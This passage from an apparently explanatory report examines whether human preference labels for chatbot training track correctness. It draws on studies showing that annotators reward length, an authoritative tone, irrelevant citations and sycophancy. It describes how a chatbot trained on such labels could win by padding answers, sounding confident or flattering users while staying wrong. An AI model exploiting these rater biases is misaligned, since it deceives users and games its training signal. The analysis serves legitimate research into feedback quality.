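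The choice between a straight line and a logarithm also matters for response features. Chen and colleagues measured length by the logarithm of the number of words, so an increase from 50 words to 100 counts as much as an increase from 200 to 400. With the plain number of words, the second increase counts four times as much as the first.

### When the wrong answer wins

Suppose a regression finds a weight of 0.8 for being correct, 0.5 per standard deviation of length and 0.4 per standard deviation of assertiveness. The weight on correctness has the expected sign, and in a large dataset it would be highly significant. The table shows how often annotators would nevertheless choose a correct answer over a wrong one:

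| The wrong answer is | Correct answer's lead | Correct answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Equally long and assertive | 0.8 | 69.0% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.3 | 57.4% |
| One standard deviation longer and more assertive | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Two standard deviations longer and more assertive | −1.0 | 26.9% |

In the third row, the wrong answer gains 0.5 from its length and 0.4 from its tone, for a total of 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 the other answer gains from being correct. The wrong answer therefore wins more often, even though annotators prefer correct answers when everything else is equal.

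Such pairs needn't be rare. If length and assertiveness follow separate normal distributions and are unrelated to correctness, the wrong answer is more likely to be chosen in about 19% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The correct answer still wins about two-thirds of the time overall, so a developer looking only at that figure might be satisfied. But a chatbot trained on these labels would gain more from making its answers one standard deviation longer and more assertive than from turning a wrong answer into a right one, and writing more words is usually easier.

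A test of theoretical validity for preference labels therefore has to cover the coefficients' relative sizes as well as their signs. One way to express relative size is to divide one coefficient by another. Here 0.8 divided by 0.5 is 1.6, so being correct counts as much as 1.6 standard deviations of length. Economists do the same when they divide a coefficient by the coefficient on price to get a value in dollars.

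Theory doesn't determine the exact ratio. No amount of extra explanation should make up for a wrong medicine dose, but a thorough essay on the French Revolution with one wrong date could reasonably beat a short one with no wrong dates. The researcher has to decide what size to expect for a particular purpose and write it down beforehand, along with the sign. For example, a developer might require a correct answer to win at least 90% of the time against a wrong one that is one standard deviation longer and more assertive. If the other weights stayed the same, correctness would need a weight of about 3.1, almost four times the estimate. Part of the shortfall could come from mistakes in recording which answers were correct, since these also shrink the weight.

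Testing relative size also takes more data than testing signs. Suppose each of the three weights has a standard error of 0.04 and the errors in the estimates are unrelated. Every weight is then at least ten standard errors from zero, but the lead of −0.1 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the researcher can't be confident that the wrong answer is the favorite. It would still be clear that the labels fall far short of the 90% requirement.

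The example gives assertiveness the same weight in right and wrong answers, but theory predicts that it helps right answers and hurts wrong ones. To test this, the researcher can add a feature that equals a response's assertiveness if the response is correct and zero if it isn't. The original weight then applies to assertiveness in wrong answers, and should be negative.

### How well the regression should predict

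There is no good reason to apply Mitchell and Carson's minimum R-squared of 0.15 to preference labels. For choices, researchers often use the pseudo-R-squared instead, which is

1 − L/L₀

where L is the log-likelihood of the fitted model (a measure of how probable it makes the actual choices) and L₀ is the same measure for a model with only a constant. Hanemann and Kanninen say that no threshold for this number is generally accepted. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one response in every pair, and a regression predicts this perfectly. Its pseudo-R-squared would be 0.12, so the best possible model of these labels would fail the 0.15 rule.

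The rule can also be too easy to pass. In the PRISM regression, the effects of model and position alone gave an ordinary R-squared within conversations of 0.195, so a regression with no information about what the responses said would have passed. Adding twelve text features raised the R-squared to 0.256.

Accuracy, the share of choices that the regression predicts correctly, is easier to understand, but disagreement between annotators limits it. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the best prediction is always A, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. In a dataset where half the pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half split 60 to 40, no regression that ignores who is choosing can be right more than 75% of the time.

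A developer can estimate this limit by having two annotators judge each pair. In the last example, two randomly chosen annotators would agree 67% of the time, which puts the limit between 67% and 79%, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread evenly. Information about annotators could raise the limit if they disagree because they want different things, but not if they are guessing.

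The regression by Sharma and colleagues correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset correctly predicted about 72%. This suggests that the 23 features leave out little of what the larger model learned to predict. Both could be close to the limit that disagreement among people sets on accuracy, but showing that would require several people's judgments of the same pairs.

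Li and colleagues report accuracy of about 80% for most of their judges, but 32 of the 33 were language models. A single model that always gives the same verdict on a pair doesn't disagree with itself, so disagreement doesn't limit how well a regression could predict its verdicts, as it does for a crowd of people. An accuracy of 80% for such a judge may therefore be further from the best achievable accuracy than 71% is for a crowd.

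High accuracy doesn't make labels valid, either. If annotators always chose the longer response, a regression on length would predict every label, and correctness would have no effect. Accuracy also gives a prediction made with 51% confidence the same weight as one made with 99%, a weakness that Hanemann and Kanninen point out for yes/no surveys. It also helps to check that responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time.

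Held-out accuracy protects against coefficients that only fit the noise in one sample, which is a real danger with 29 properties and 400 pairs. The choice of what to hold out also matters. Chen and colleagues held out whole participants, so their regression had to predict the choices of people it had no data on. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, excluding pairs with equal ratings. A more flexible model that could learn curved relationships and combinations of features did only 1.1 percentage points better, so the weighted sum probably missed little.

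A more demanding test used later turns in each PRISM conversation, where participants rated two responses from the same chatbot, so differences between chatbots couldn't help the prediction. The weights from the opening messages predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the regression's success with the opening messages may therefore have come from differences between the chatbots that wrote the responses.

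## Correctness and confident wording

The expected sign for correctness is positive, and it is better supported than that of any other response feature. Most of the evidence shows that annotators tend to prefer correct responses. It is harder to estimate how strong this preference is compared with their others, because researchers need to know which responses are correct, and the people and models who check the responses make mistakes too.

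### Ten types of error and one overall score

In the early study *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined which errors lower the overall score that people give a response. They collected 900 responses to requests to summarize a news article, write a product description or answer a how-to question. Four language models (MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command) wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets that supplied the requests.

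One group of crowdworkers checked each response for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to do things a chatbot can't do, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

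The researchers then related the scores to the errors with a Lasso regression, which software usually fits by minimizing

½ × average squared prediction error + α × sum of the weights' absolute sizes

The second term, which an ordinary regression lacks, is a penalty that shrinks every weight and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight, and all six lowered the score, as theory predicts. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones, so people seemed to mind a false answer much less than a refusal.

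Lasso's penalty reduces the weights of rare errors most. If an error type occurs in a share p of responses and is unrelated to the other types, Lasso reduces its weight by α / (p(1 − p)). Crowdworkers found factual errors in about 6% of responses, so that weight should lose roughly 0.18 points. Refusals occurred in about 2% and should lose 0.54 points, so the penalty can't explain why refusal received more weight than factual errors. Harmful content occurred in about 0.3% and would lose 3 points. Even if every harmful response had received the minimum score of 1, which is 2.65 points below the average of 3.65, Lasso would probably have given harm no weight, so its absence from the results is not evidence that people don't mind harmful responses.

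Overlap between error types could also explain the small weight on factual errors. A summary that changes a figure from a news article is inconsistent with the request and probably also factually wrong. If two types of error always occurred together and lowered a response's score by one point in total, Lasso's penalty would be the same whether it assigned the whole point to one type or half to each. When they nearly always occur together, Lasso tends to keep whichever predicts slightly better and drop the other. Hosking and colleagues checked for this by leaving out each error type in turn. If Lasso had given inconsistency the weight that belonged to factual errors, the weight on factual errors should have risen sharply when inconsistency was left out. The changes were generally minor, so overlap is probably not the main reason for the small weight.

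### Did the annotators notice?

People can only penalize errors they notice. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring a pair of responses and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors. Median earnings were over £13 an hour, which works out at less than a minute and a half per pair for scoring and less than three minutes for checking. The researchers told the checkers to use Wikipedia or Google, but three minutes isn't long to verify two product descriptions. Agreement between checkers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors.

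The checkers also had trouble separating factual errors from other faults. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements, yet the checkers marked more factual errors in them, presumably because they had already decided the responses were bad. This makes factual errors look more closely related to overall quality than they are, so even the small weight on factual errors could be too large.

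The checkers also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. This suggests that people give errors more weight when they have just been asked to look for them. But the checkers supplied both the error judgments and the overall scores, so a checker's general impression of a response could have influenced both.

### Errors in confident answers

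Hosking and colleagues then varied the style of the responses. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound uncertain or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 responses, including some written without any such instruction. Crowdworkers again checked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves. These are the percentages in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

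| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers did in every row, and they ranked the tones in the opposite order. The crowdworkers found errors least often in the authoritative responses, while the researchers found them there about twice as often as in the cautious ones.

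The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each row, so these figures are rough. The 12-point difference between the error rates they found for cautious and authoritative responses is about 1.6 standard errors and may be due to chance. The more important result is that crowdworkers missed more errors in authoritative responses. The shortfall was 22 points, compared with 5 for cautious responses, a difference of a little over two standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that confident wording hides errors, though a larger check would be welcome.

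Asking for caution changed the tone of the answers, but it also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The cautious answers that weren't refusals tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness was also strongly correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. This correlation alone isn't a failure of theoretical validity, because confident wording should lower the quality only of incorrect answers. To test for a failure, the researchers would have had to compare the effect of assertiveness on quality in responses with and without errors.

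"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. But the models differed in many other ways, so this is hard to attribute to the feedback.

### Minor, moderate and severe errors

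Li and colleagues, whose regressions appeared in the previous section, used real users' votes on Chatbot Arena instead of crowdworkers' scores. Of their 29 properties, 21 are general, such as being clear or sounding authoritative, and 5 apply only to certain requests, such as correcting a user's mistake. The other three are GPT-4-Turbo's counts of minor, moderate and severe errors.

The table shows how often a response with fewer errors of each kind would win if the two responses were otherwise alike, averaged over request types. The second row comes from the same regression on GPT-4-Turbo's choices.

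| Judge | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |

Users did respond to severe errors, and the signs are as expected except for minor errors, where the effect is reversed but negligible. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is, but this comparison has two problems.

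Users disagree with each other, which shrinks all of their weights. Ranking the properties separately for each judge avoids this problem, and users and GPT-4-Turbo still differ, so the difference isn't just noise. GPT-4-Turbo ranked having fewer severe errors first among the 29 properties for 8 of the 11 types of request. Users ranked it first for only 4, including exam and knowledge questions. For requests about code, it wasn't in users' top three, which were novelty, rich information and length.

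The other problem is harder to fix. GPT-4-Turbo both marked the errors and judged the responses, so it had an advantage over users in responding to the marked errors. When it marked a true statement as an error, it would presumably also penalize the response, while a user who knew the statement was true would not. Four of the researchers reviewed a sample of the markings and fully agreed with them for 75 of 100 responses.

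The error markings also include faults other than false statements. In one example, a user wanted a day in Paris with no museums, and GPT-4-Turbo marked a museum visit in the response as an error. The same visit also counts against the response under a separate property, satisfying the user's constraints. The regression divides the effect of this one fault between two variables, so users may object to errors more than the weight on errors suggests.

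An authoritative tone was among users' three most preferred properties for exam questions and for practical writing such as emails. Admitting limitations was among their three least preferred for 9 of the 11 types of request. This may reflect a dislike of honest uncertainty, but the property includes admissions such as not being able to access the internet, and a user who wanted an answer has good reason to prefer a response that provides one.

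### Known errors and newer models

Researchers who insert errors into answers themselves don't have to find them. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) did this to test AI judges in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each question, then put factual errors into one of them. Three non-expert annotators compared the answers. They called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the answer without the inserted errors in 76.8% of the rest.

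Under the previous section's formula for ties, these figures imply a weight of about 1.0 on correctness. The weight clearly has the right sign, and it is larger than the 0.5 that the regression on Chatbot Arena votes gives for severe errors. The two weights are not strictly comparable, though, because the noise in the labels differs and, in Chatbot Arena, the response with more errors may have only one more than the other. The 1.0 is also far below the weight of 3.1 that the developer in the earlier example would need. About four in ten judgments either favored the answer with the inserted errors or were ties.

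AI judges weren't reliably better than people. GPT-4o chose the right answer 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 78% with an elaborate one. When it also had a tool that checked facts on the web, it scored 81% with the simple prompt and 80% with the elaborate one. The results suggest that a large part of the difficulty, for both people and models, is noticing the errors.

Smaller and more recent evidence points the same way. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared answers that a language model had also scored for correctness. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good and agreed with the model's ranking in 41 of the other 57, or 72% (95% interval 59% to 82%). The comparison was meant to validate the model's scores, so it can't also validate the labels, because either could have been wrong where they disagreed.

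Labels therefore seem to reflect correctness, but imperfectly, for newer models too. The finding about confident wording is less secure, because none of these later studies varied assertiveness while holding correctness fixed. The experimental evidence still comes from models released in 2023. It is plausible, but not established, that annotators now have more reason to rely on tone, since current models make fewer obvious mistakes and their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

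Annotators' working conditions have also changed. The annotation protocol for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, let annotators consult search engines and leading language models, which judged whether a response was correct. It also discarded pairs with no clear preference. Labels collected this way should follow correctness more closely than the quick judgments of 2023, though they now partly reflect the language models' judgments.

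### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations allow a more specific test. A citation that supports a claim should make raters more likely to prefer the response, one that contradicts the claim should make them less likely to prefer it, and an irrelevant one should have no effect or a negative one.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from members of the public on pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. In a Bradley-Terry regression, answers with more citations tended to get more votes, with a weight of 0.21 per standard deviation. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to classify each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no significant effect.

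Only the first of these results matches the theory. Miroyan and colleagues' conclusion that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations is a little too strong. With 800 conversations, each weight has a standard error of at least 0.07, so a difference of 0.2 in favor of supporting citations could go undetected. The evidence for a positive weight on irrelevant citations is stronger, since the estimate is nearly four standard errors above zero. Probably few users open the links, and a page on roughly the right subject looks much like one that supports the claim.

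Experts might check more carefully. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar website where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 of the site's votes, along with 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators from another dataset, ResearchQA. The annotators in both datasets had access to the cited sources.

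In the SciArena votes, a response was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win for each standard deviation by which it had more citations than the other response, and 1.8 points more likely to win for each standard deviation by which its citations were more varied. The number of citations had a negative effect among researchers and a positive one among the public.

Expertise may explain this difference, but the two regressions also differ. Hou and colleagues controlled for the variety of sources and for how much unique content each response had, and both models in a SciArena comparison received the same retrieved papers. Only an analysis in which experts and non-experts judge the same pairs could separate these explanations.

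In the ResearchQA data, some responses had citations with no entry in the reference list, or entries that were never cited. These mismatches should clearly count against a response, and a one-standard-deviation increase in them lowered its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Hou and colleagues call this a sensible reaction. It is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experts check whether a source supports the claim, because a reader can spot a missing reference without opening any source.

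### When noise in correctness looks like a taste for confidence

Errors in recorded correctness shrink its weight in the regression. They can also give assertiveness a weight even when annotators don't care about it.

Suppose people's ratings depend only on correctness, so the true weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for assertiveness. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.4 because well-informed answers tend to sound confident. The researcher measures correctness with random error that also has a variance of 1. The measure then has a variance of 2, half of which comes from correctness itself, so its reliability is 0.5.

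A regression chooses the weights that reproduce how the ratings vary with each recorded feature. If b is the weight on recorded correctness and c the weight on assertiveness, this means

2b + 0.4c = 1

0.4b + c = 0.4

The left sides contain the variances of the recorded features and the covariance between them. The right sides are the features' covariances with the ratings, which are 1 for correctness and 0.4 for assertiveness. The second equation gives c = 0.4 − 0.4b, and substituting this into the first gives 1.84b = 0.84, so b is about 0.46 and c about 0.22. The labels therefore seem to reward assertiveness, even though they respond only to correctness.

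The recorded measure doesn't fully capture whether an answer is correct. When a researcher has recorded two answers as equally correct, the more assertive one is still more likely to be correct, because assertiveness and correctness are correlated. People rate it higher for its correctness, but the regression attributes the difference to its tone.

A larger dataset makes the mistake more convincing. If everything else that affects the ratings has a variance of 1, the false weight of 0.22 is less than two standard errors from zero with 100 ratings, but about 17 with 10,000. With 10,000 ratings, researchers who test only for significance would almost certainly report that people reward confident wording.

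Users' apparent liking for an authoritative tone in answers to exam questions could partly reflect a liking for correct answers, because GPT-4-Turbo recorded errors imperfectly and authoritative answers may be right more often. The regression on response features by Sharma and colleagues has the same weakness, since it also relied on a language model's judgments.

If assertive answers are wrong more often, the false weight has the opposite sign. With a correlation of −0.4, the regression in the example gives assertiveness a weight of −0.22, which could hide a real preference for confident wording. When Hosking and colleagues checked responses themselves, they found more errors in the authoritative ones, which suggests a negative correlation.

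The errors may also be systematic. Crowdworkers missed more mistakes in authoritative responses, so they overrated the correctness of those responses. If they overrate correctness by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of assertiveness, on top of the random error, the false weight on assertiveness falls from 0.22 to −0.01. The two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel in that weight, but the weight on correctness is still 0.46 instead of 1.

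When the labels and the record of correctness contain the same mistakes, the estimated weight on correctness can be too large. For example, if annotators followed a language model's verdict and the researcher used the same model to record which responses were correct, the regression would mostly measure the model's agreement with itself.

Misclassified citations could also make users seem to reward irrelevant citations in the *Search Arena* results, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain why the reported weights for irrelevant and supporting citations are almost the same. Suppose users reward only supporting citations, but the language model labels a quarter of them irrelevant and a quarter of the irrelevant ones supporting. In a simple model with equal numbers of each, citations labeled irrelevant would get only about a third of the weight of those labeled supporting.

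### Checking correctness more than once

The most direct remedy is to measure correctness again. If several people check each response and their random errors are independent, the average of their checks is more reliable than any single one. In the example, the weights approach their true values of 1 and 0 as the number of checks rises:

| Checks per response | Reliability of the average | Weight on correctness | Weight on assertiveness |
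|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The improvement is slow, and nine checks per response would be expensive. Two checks are enough to correct the regression mathematically. Because the random errors are independent, the two sets of checks vary together only through true correctness, so the covariance between them estimates its variance. In the example that covariance is 1. Replacing the 2 in the first equation with 1 gives

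b + 0.4c = 1

0.4b + c = 0.4

and the solution is b = 1 and c = 0, the true weights. This arithmetic is exact for ratings. For choices between two responses, where the regression is logistic, researchers need related methods that are more complicated and often approximate.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the researcher thinks reliability is 0.4 when it is 0.5, the corrected weights are 1.31 and −0.13, and people who are indifferent to assertiveness seem to dislike it. The corrected weights also have larger standard errors than the uncorrected ones, so the method needs more data.

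Repeating a check doesn't remove mistakes that the checkers share. If nine crowdworkers all trust a confident tone, their average rating will be very consistent but still overstate the correctness of assertive responses. Two language models trained on similar text may also miss the same errors. Combining different kinds of check, such as a web search and a specialist's opinion, would be better.

Another method is to have experts check a random sample of the data. The researcher uses that sample to predict true correctness from the crowdworkers' record and the response's assertiveness, then replaces the record with this prediction in the main regression. This accounts for the crowdworkers' trust in confident wording, because the experts' checks show how large it is. The 300 responses that Hosking and colleagues checked themselves could be used for this, but with about 60 per instruction, the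 predictions would be imprecise.

### Changing one feature on purpose

Researchers can also insert errors into answers to create pairs in which correctness and assertiveness are unrelated. If the correlation in the example is 0 instead of 0.4, the weight on assertiveness is exactly 0, however noisy the record of correctness is. The weight on correctness is still only 0.5, but the researcher no longer mistakes one preference for the other. Inserting the errors also removes most of the noise, because the researcher knows where they are. Some noise remains because the original answers may contain other errors.

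A useful test of confident wording has four versions of each answer. A response about the capital of Australia could say "Canberra" or "Sydney", either flatly or with "I think". Comparing the two "Canberra" versions shows whether confidence helps a correct answer, and comparing the two "Sydney" versions shows whether it hurts an incorrect one. Comparing a hesitant "Canberra" with a confident "Sydney" shows whether correctness or confidence matters more. With 400 labels for each comparison, the percentage choosing either response has a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

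To test the effect of confident wording, editing a response is safer than asking a model to change its tone. The hidden instructions in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues also affected refusals, length and possibly accuracy, so the cautious and authoritative responses differed in more than their confidence. If the only edit is adding "I think", researchers can be fairly sure what annotators are responding to. The edited response still has to read naturally, or annotators may reject it for being awkward.

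Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges by changing only the reference list of one response in each ResearchQA pair. Scrambling the words in the titles or giving wrong publication years made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose the response. Swapping the web addresses between references made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it, and the effect was significant for two of the judges. The edits showed that the judges were sensitive to faulty references. A researcher might have doubted this based on the earlier regression, which found no strong penalty for mismatched citations among the same judges.

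The judges reacted less to impossible future dates than to wrong dates in the past, so it isn't clear that they were checking whether the references were valid. They had no access to the sources. A similar experiment could give human annotators the sources and replace a supporting page with an irrelevant one on the same subject, leaving the rest of the response unchanged. If annotators chose the two versions equally often, that would be much stronger evidence than two similar regression weights that they ignore whether a source supports the claim.

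## Length, formatting and agreement with the user

Labelers should prefer correct answers to incorrect ones in almost any conversation, but length and agreement with the user have no general expected sign, because a long answer can be thorough or padded and a user can be right or wrong. Although researchers have published many estimates for both features, partly because length is easy to measure, it is harder to say which estimates would be evidence against the labels' validity.

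### What a coefficient on length measures

As explained earlier, length acts as a proxy for completeness when the regression leaves completeness out. Suppose ratings rise by 1 point for each standard deviation of completeness and fall by 0.2 for each standard deviation of length, because readers dislike padding. If the correlation between completeness and length is 0.6, a regression on length alone gives it a coefficient of

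−0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4

The readers dislike padding but seem to like long answers, possibly because longer answers are more complete. A regression holds constant only the features that the researcher measured, so a positive coefficient on length is evidence of a problem only if the regression also includes a good measure of completeness, or if someone padded the answers on purpose.

Adjusting for length can also remove too much. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. It treats length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a route through which a chatbot influences the verdict but shouldn't. The adjustment brought the benchmark's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, so the AI judge had probably been giving length more weight than people do. But if a chatbot's answers are longer because they include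 more useful information, the adjustment also removes some of the credit for that information.

### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each chatbot a score based on the votes it wins. In August 2024 its operators added features of writing style to this regression, a method set out in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B becomes

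1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ·z)))

where θ_A and θ_B are the chatbots' scores, z is a list of differences in style, and γ is a list of weights. The difference in length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and the differences in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases have the same form. An answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as much longer than one of 20, with a difference of 0.33, while 520 tokens is hardly longer than 500, with a difference of 0.02. LMSYS then rescales the features to make their weights comparable.

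In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to the regression. These are the weights from both years, including a 2024 version without length:

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
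| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the chatbots have equal scores. Formatting matters much less than length. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the apparent importance of lists, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

Because each chatbot has its own score, the popularity of a generally long-winded chatbot doesn't add to the weight on length. But a chatbot may write a longer answer than usual because it has more to say. LMSYS acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomized trials to separate the two effects.

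The regression contains no measure of correctness, so it can't show whether length outweighs errors. The earlier regression on Chatbot Arena votes, which used GPT-4-Turbo's error counts, gave severe errors a weight of about 0.5. Taken at face value, two standard deviations of extra length would make up for a severe error. This comparison is only rough because the two regressions differ so much, but it suggests that length has more than a trivial influence.

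Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. It isn't obvious which ranking is better. Someone choosing a chatbot may want the original ranking, which includes whatever users gain from longer answers, but a developer who wants to know which chatbot is more accurate would probably learn more from the adjusted one.

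Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) still describes style control in its *FAQ* as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, though the weights may have changed since 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Controlling for loading time is easier to justify than controlling for length. People may reasonably dislike waiting, but a slow connection doesn't make the text worse, so the delay should not affect a label meant to compare texts.

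Tone had small effects in the 2025 regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The weights were 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones, and emoji made almost no difference. Raw win rates show a larger difference, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time, but they don't account for length or for which chatbots tend to be enthusiastic.

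Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. If so, the voters were rewarding chatbots for doing what the user asked, and it would have been wrong to expect them to penalize negativity.

### Longer and more flattering replies in PRISM-X

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM study, held two years earlier. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had trained two others on PRISM ratings, one with an adjustment for each participant's own ratings, and had given the fourth a description of the participant in its prompt.

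Participants wrote an opening message and chose the best of the four replies. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked the conversations and rated each from 0 to 100.

Each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. Between two otherwise similar replies, one that was 100 characters longer would be chosen 61% of the time. The ordinary model's first replies averaged only 306 characters, or about 50 words, so 100 characters is an extra sentence or two, which was plausibly often useful. The same preference would be more worrying between 600-word answers that differed by 200 words.

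The length of a whole conversation is harder to interpret because people may write more to a model they like, which then writes more too. Kirk and colleagues therefore focused on first replies, whose length can't result from the participant's later interest. When they added length to their regressions, the advantages of the two trained models shrank considerably, but the model with individual adjustments stayed ahead of the ordinary model.

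They also had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend rather than a tool, specificity meant giving concrete and tailored content, and opinionatedness meant taking clear positions. These are the effects of one additional point on each trait, with the other traits and length held constant:

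| Trait | Effect on the 0–100 rating | Multiplies the odds of being ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +4.88 | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy | +2.25 | 1.18 |
| Relationship-seeking | +1.11 | 1.12 |
| Opinionatedness | Not significant | 1.07 |

After controlling for length, the 95% interval for the effect of sycophancy on ratings is 1.82 to 2.69, so length doesn't explain the effect away. Leaving length out would probably have made the effect look larger, because more sycophantic replies tended to be longer and people tended to prefer longer replies. The figures for being ranked first come from comparisons between four conversations that began with the same message, so a participant's good mood or an easy opening question can't account for them.

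Sycophancy by this definition should have a negative coefficient, since nobody needs excessive agreement. The positive coefficient looks like a failure of theoretical validity, but it depends on which replies GPT-5.4 scored as excessively agreeable. Participants talked about their values, controversial subjects and their emotional wellbeing, and many of these conversations had no correct answer to check against. GPT-5.4 might have scored a kind reply to a stressed person as sycophantic. Its scores were very consistent when the researchers ran it again, which is evidence that the scores are reliable, but not that they are valid.

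The effect of sycophancy is also modest. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy than the other two. Each point of sycophancy adds 2.25 points to the rating, so this difference accounts for about 1.1 points of their overall lead of about 7. Their advantage in specificity accounts for about 2.2. Flattery seems to have helped the trained models, but people also had better reasons to prefer them, such as their specificity.

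### Sentiment and politeness

If annotators rewarded pleasantness in general, cheerful and polite responses should win more often. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for this in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues also used. It has 160,800 training pairs. The correlation with being preferred was about 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers. The preferred responses were therefore only about 0.03 standard deviations more positive than the rejected ones. They were also an average of 16 characters longer.

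These results are reassuring, but less so than they appear, because the correlations compare all preferred responses with all rejected ones rather than the two responses in each pair. A preferred response about a funeral is bound to be gloomier than a rejected one about a birthday party, and such topic differences make the correlation smaller.

The measurements may also include text that the two responses share. Each record in HH-RLHF contains the earlier conversation as well as the final reply. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of about 950 characters and refusal rates of 72–73% for both preferred and rejected responses, which seem high for final replies alone. If the sentiment and politeness measures also cover the earlier conversation, they would understate the difference between the replies.

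Opposite effects in different contexts may also cancel out, for example if annotators want sympathy for someone grieving and a neutral tone for someone checking a tax rule.

### Matching the user's beliefs

Sharma and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence that preference labels reward agreement. They had GPT-4 answer 24 questions about each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Two of the questions were about agreement with the user's stated or implied views. The separate estimates for these two were unreliable, so the researchers combined them, which is presumably why they list 23 features in the main text.

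In the Bayesian logistic regression, no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A response that matched the user's views better than the alternative did would therefore be preferred at most about 56% of the time, other things equal. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

Matching the user's views remained among the most predictive features when the researchers left out different sixths of the data and when they removed other features one at a time. An authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive.

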